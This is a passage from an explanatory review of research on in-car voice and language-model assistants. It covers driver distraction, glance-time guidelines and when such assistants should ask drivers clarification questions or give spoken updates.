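Drivers also preferred the car that asked more. Mehler, Reimer and colleagues found in *Considering Self-Report in the Interpretation of Objective Performance Data* that Volvo drivers were more willing than Chevrolet drivers to recommend the voice system to a friend (8.4 out of 10, compared with 6.4). Volvo drivers also rated their system higher for letting them keep their eyes on the road, although they had looked away for longer. Among the Chevrolet drivers, those who had more errors were less willing to recommend the system. One driver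 said of the one-shot design that "when it actually understood me it felt like less work."

The cars may explain part of the difference. The Volvo was more luxurious and quieter, and road noise in the Chevrolet may have caused some of the errors. But drivers of the two cars gave similar ratings to using the controls by hand, so a general preference for the Volvo doesn't fully explain the difference. Mehler and colleagues suggest that the layered menu guides beginners through the task, while the one-shot system works better for people who have learned how to phrase a command. They propose testing a design that supports both.

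An assistant could do this by accepting the whole command at once and asking only about the part it is unsure of. The figures give a rough idea of when asking saves time. Suppose a wrong address has to be entered again, which takes 67 seconds in the Chevrolet and 81 in the Volvo, and reading the address back and getting a "yes" takes 4 seconds. By the basic rule, confirming every address saves time if the system gets more than 6% of them wrong in the Chevrolet, or more than 5% in the Volvo. At the recognition error rates the researchers recorded, confirming every address would save time in the Chevrolet but not in the Volvo. This estimate counts every recognition error as a wrong address that the system would otherwise have accepted, although the system would have detected some of the errors itself.

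The length of the task also matters. *Additional Findings on the Multi-Modal Demands of "Voice-Command" Interfaces* (Mehler, Reimer and colleagues, 2016) reports that one-shot commands made phone calls very easy, but workload and errors were much higher for entering an address or choosing a point of interest. That may be why the Equinox did so well in the AAA Foundation's test, which included calls and radio stations but no addresses.

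### Whether speech is safer than a screen

The main argument for voice control, despite its unfavourable workload scores from the AAA Foundation, is that operating the controls by hand is usually worse. In the MIT study, drivers looked away from the road for a total of 13.6 to 16.4 seconds when making a call by hand, and 3.3 to 10.2 seconds when making one by voice. Mehler and colleagues also found that voice commands disturbed steering less than tuning the radio by hand.

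Looking away from the road is the distraction most clearly linked to crashes. A report published by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, says that studies of crashes and near-crashes consistently find the highest risk in tasks that need both eyes and hands. It also says it is unclear how much, if at all, purely mental distraction leads to crashes, even though such distraction slows drivers' responses to brake lights.

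Studies disagree on whether phone conversations raise the risk of a crash. In 2001, Lee and colleagues cited an analysis of accident records that linked mobile phone use to four times the risk of a crash and found no benefit from hands-free phones. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, cite several later studies that recorded people's everyday driving and found no added risk from conversation. This is probably because drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving a larger gap or falling silent during a difficult manoeuvre. If so, a clarification request is safer when the driver can wait before answering.

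Voice control doesn't always keep a driver's eyes on the road. In *Multi-modal demands of a smartphone used to place calls and enter addresses*, Reimer, Mehler and colleagues (2016) compared the voice systems in a Volvo and a Chevrolet with a Samsung phone's, and found that drivers still needed to look away from the road with all three. If a question also appears on the dashboard, a driver may be tempted to glance at it even when they could answer without looking.

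The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2018) later took a milder view of voice control, concluding that drivers can complete basic commands with few errors, in very few steps and with little extra mental demand if the system is well designed. On that view, the high scores of 2014 and 2015 reflect poor systems more than a flaw in voice control.

### What the guidelines cover

American guidelines on driver distraction, summarised by Monk and colleagues, limit how long drivers look away from the road but do not limit talking. Both the carmakers' trade association and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, limit single glances away to 2 seconds. For one task, the trade association allows a total of 20 seconds of looking away, and NHTSA allows 12.

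NHTSA planned its driver distraction guidelines in three phases, covering built-in screens and controls first, then portable devices, and finally voice systems. In 2014 the AAA Foundation described the voice guidelines as forthcoming. By early 2026 NHTSA had not published them, so researchers apply the visual limits to speech.

Those limits are poorly suited to clarification requests. An assistant could ask ten confusing questions in a row and still pass if it showed nothing on the screen. A long conversation can also fail just because brief glances add up, as they do when people drive without talking to anyone. In the study by Monk and colleagues, drivers who were only following directions on a map looked at the screen for 16.5 seconds in five minutes. A limit on total glance time therefore gives designers a reason to cut a useful question if it makes the conversation longer.

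### Language-model assistants at the wheel

Monk and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Exponent and for Google, tested Gemini Live on public roads in Maryland. They recruited 32 drivers who already used a voice assistant at least three times a week, aiming to end up with 24. A small device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every few seconds, and the driver had to press a switch in response.

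| Task | Vibrations missed | Average length of a glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a map on the screen | 29% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free phone call | 43% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
| One request to Gemini Live | 45% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Conversation with Gemini Live | 43% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| Checking sums and memorising words | 52% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

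Talking to Gemini Live took about as much attention as a phone call. In conversations of up to 14 exchanges or six minutes, drivers didn't miss more of the test's vibrations as they went on. This suggests that an extra turn for clarification prolongs the distraction without increasing it. However, the researchers acknowledge that the vibration test is poor at telling moderate workloads apart. Its results for single requests did not differ significantly from those for the memory test, which was supposed to be much harder.

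Drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini Live, and during single requests they looked at the screen for about 16% of the time, compared with roughly 8% in longer conversations. Between these glances, they looked at the road for an average of 3.9 seconds, less than the 6 seconds that earlier research found sufficient to regain awareness of the traffic. A clarification request in an open conversation requires no new taps, but a spoken question loses much of its advantage if the driver has to tap again before answering.

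The drivers chose their own topics and had no task that required Gemini Live to understand them. The experiment therefore shows the demands of talking to Gemini Live while driving, but not those of clearing up a misunderstanding with it.

In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) had 40 people drive in a simulator with a ChatGPT-based companion, with one that spoke only prepared lines, and with no companion. Drivers' acceleration and lane position varied less with ChatGPT than in the other two conditions. They also trusted it more than the scripted companion and preferred it.

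Steadier drivers aren't necessarily more attentive. Drivers dealing with spoken e-mail can make fewer steering movements because they are reacting less to the road. To tell whether steadier drivers are also more attentive, an experiment needs a measure like braking time, which Lee and colleagues used. The companion was also there to chat and show empathy, and drivers may take a remark about the weather less seriously than a question they must answer correctly.

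Carmakers have been adding language models to their cars. Bond and colleagues mention BMW's work with Amazon's Alexa, Mercedes-Benz's tests of ChatGPT, and Volkswagen's use of ChatGPT in some of its models and of Google's Gemini in its phone app. They add that most in-car systems in 2025 still relied on fixed commands. Such a system rejects "I'm freezing", and the driver has to find the right command. A language model can interpret the remark, but the right response could be to turn up the heating, warm the seat or close a window. As assistants get better at interpreting what drivers say, they therefore have to handle more ambiguous requests.

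CAR-bench's rule that an assistant should look for information before asking the driver would work well for "I'm freezing" if a window is open. Two of its researchers, Kirmayr and Stappen, work for BMW, but the company's cars may follow different rules.

### Spoken updates that need no answer

Kirmayr also led the experiment in *What Are You Doing?*, which concerns long tasks such as finding an address in an e-mail and planning a charging stop on the way. Forty-five employees of a car company sat in a mock-up of a car and gave an assistant tasks that took it 26 or 45 seconds. In half of the trials, the assistant worked in silence and then reported everything at once. In the others, it spoke every five seconds to say what it was doing or had found, and ended with a short summary. Participants did half of the tasks while using mouse clicks to keep a simulated car in its lane.

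The table shows the effect of the updates. The effect size, d*z*, is the average difference between the two versions relative to how much that difference varied from person to person. A value of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Rating | Effect of spoken updates (d*z*) |
|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1.01 |
| User experience | 0.54 |
| Trust | 0.38 |
| Task load | −0.26 |

The assistant took the same time in both versions, but people thought the one with updates was faster. For the 45-second task, they rated its speed 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 for the silent version. The other effects are less certain. Trust rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but the range within the margin of error almost included zero. Task load fell by about 4 points out of 100, mainly because people were less frustrated. Their ratings of mental demand didn't change significantly.

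The researchers had expected the updates to increase the load because they interrupt more often, but participants said small pieces were easier to absorb than one long report. All of these results are ratings, however. The experiment doesn't show whether people steered better or worse while the assistant was talking, so it can't establish that updates are safe on the road.

These results also don't show that drivers would welcome questions, since a driver can ignore an update but has to answer a question. Monk and colleagues review research that found speaking interferes with driving more than listening does. Questions would probably still make the assistant seem faster, because they also break the silence and show that it is working, but they may not reduce task load as the updates did. Replacing one of the updates with a question would be an easy way to test this.

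Some updates can partly replace a clarification question. When the assistant says "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts", a driver who meant another Bergheim can object before it plans the route. In the silent version of that task, the driver would have heard the name only after 33 seconds. Like any implicit confirmation, such an update prevents a mistake only if the driver objects. The assistant in this experiment never made a mistake, so nobody had to correct it.

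In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the assistant should tell them when it was uncertain or decide for itself. Participants agreed that it should ask about ambiguous requests, however much they trusted it. They also wanted it to check before contacting people or sending e-mail, where a mistake could be embarrassing. One said that for a fast-food stop it should "just take the faster one." Another wanted it to remember the answers and ask less often next time. These preferences closely match the basic rule of asking more often when an error would be more serious. However, they come from people sitting in a stationary mock-up, with no traffic to deal with.

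### Choosing the moment to ask

A passenger can see the road and stop talking when the traffic gets difficult, which Lee and colleagues pointed out the in-car computers of their time could not do. But a driver may find it easier to stop talking to a computer than to a person.

Passengers' good timing may not make a difference. Monk and colleagues cite a 2018 review that found that talking to a passenger slows drivers' reactions about as much as talking on the phone. If passengers regularly fell silent at the right moment, their conversation should do less harm than a phone call. Perhaps they don't do it often enough, or perhaps it helps only in rare emergencies that barely affect the average.

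The braking experiment suggests that moving a question to a quieter stretch of road would make the delay it causes less dangerous, though no shorter. Drivers reacted about 0.32 seconds more slowly on a busy road with many junctions than on a simple one, and the e-mail system added 0.31 seconds on both. Together, the two raised the average reaction time from roughly 0.85 seconds to 1.5, and a car at 40 miles an hour travels another 11 metres in the extra time. The same delay is more dangerous on a busy road because the driver has less room to spare and is more likely to need to brake.

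Kousidis and colleagues built a system on this principle that stops talking when driving becomes demanding. Such a system needs a way to pause and resume a dialogue, a problem Villing has studied in cars. A weather report can continue from where it stopped. A question often can't, because "...or Peter Hall?" makes no sense to a driver who has spent the last ten seconds merging. The assistant has to repeat the whole question, which takes less time if the question is short, and it may also have to remind her that she wanted to make a call.

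Another approach is to let the driver decide when to talk. Semmens and colleagues asked drivers, "Is now a good time?" Drivers know things that a car's sensors may miss, such as whether they are looking for a turning. But asking this takes about as long as asking which of two contacts named Peter the driver means, so it makes more sense before a longer exchange, such as choosing between three hotels.

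In simulated traffic, drivers have generally done better when they could decide when to open a spoken e-mail. In demanding traffic, however, drivers with this control anticipated braking less well even when they weren't dealing with an e-mail, possibly because deciding when to open the next one took some attention. An assistant's unanswered question might have a similar effect if the driver knows the assistant is waiting for an answer.

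Drivers pause a conversation when they need to concentrate on the road, so a driver who doesn't answer "Which Peter?" may still have heard the question. Repeating it after two seconds, as a system might do at home, would interrupt her while she is concentrating. It would be better for the assistant to wait, keep the unfinished command, and accept "Novak" as the answer twenty seconds later.

If the effects of a voice task last for anything like 27 seconds, a driver who answers a question just before a red light turns green would still be recovering from it as she crosses the junction. This would make red lights a less suitable time for questions, even though the car is standing still and the driver has little to do.
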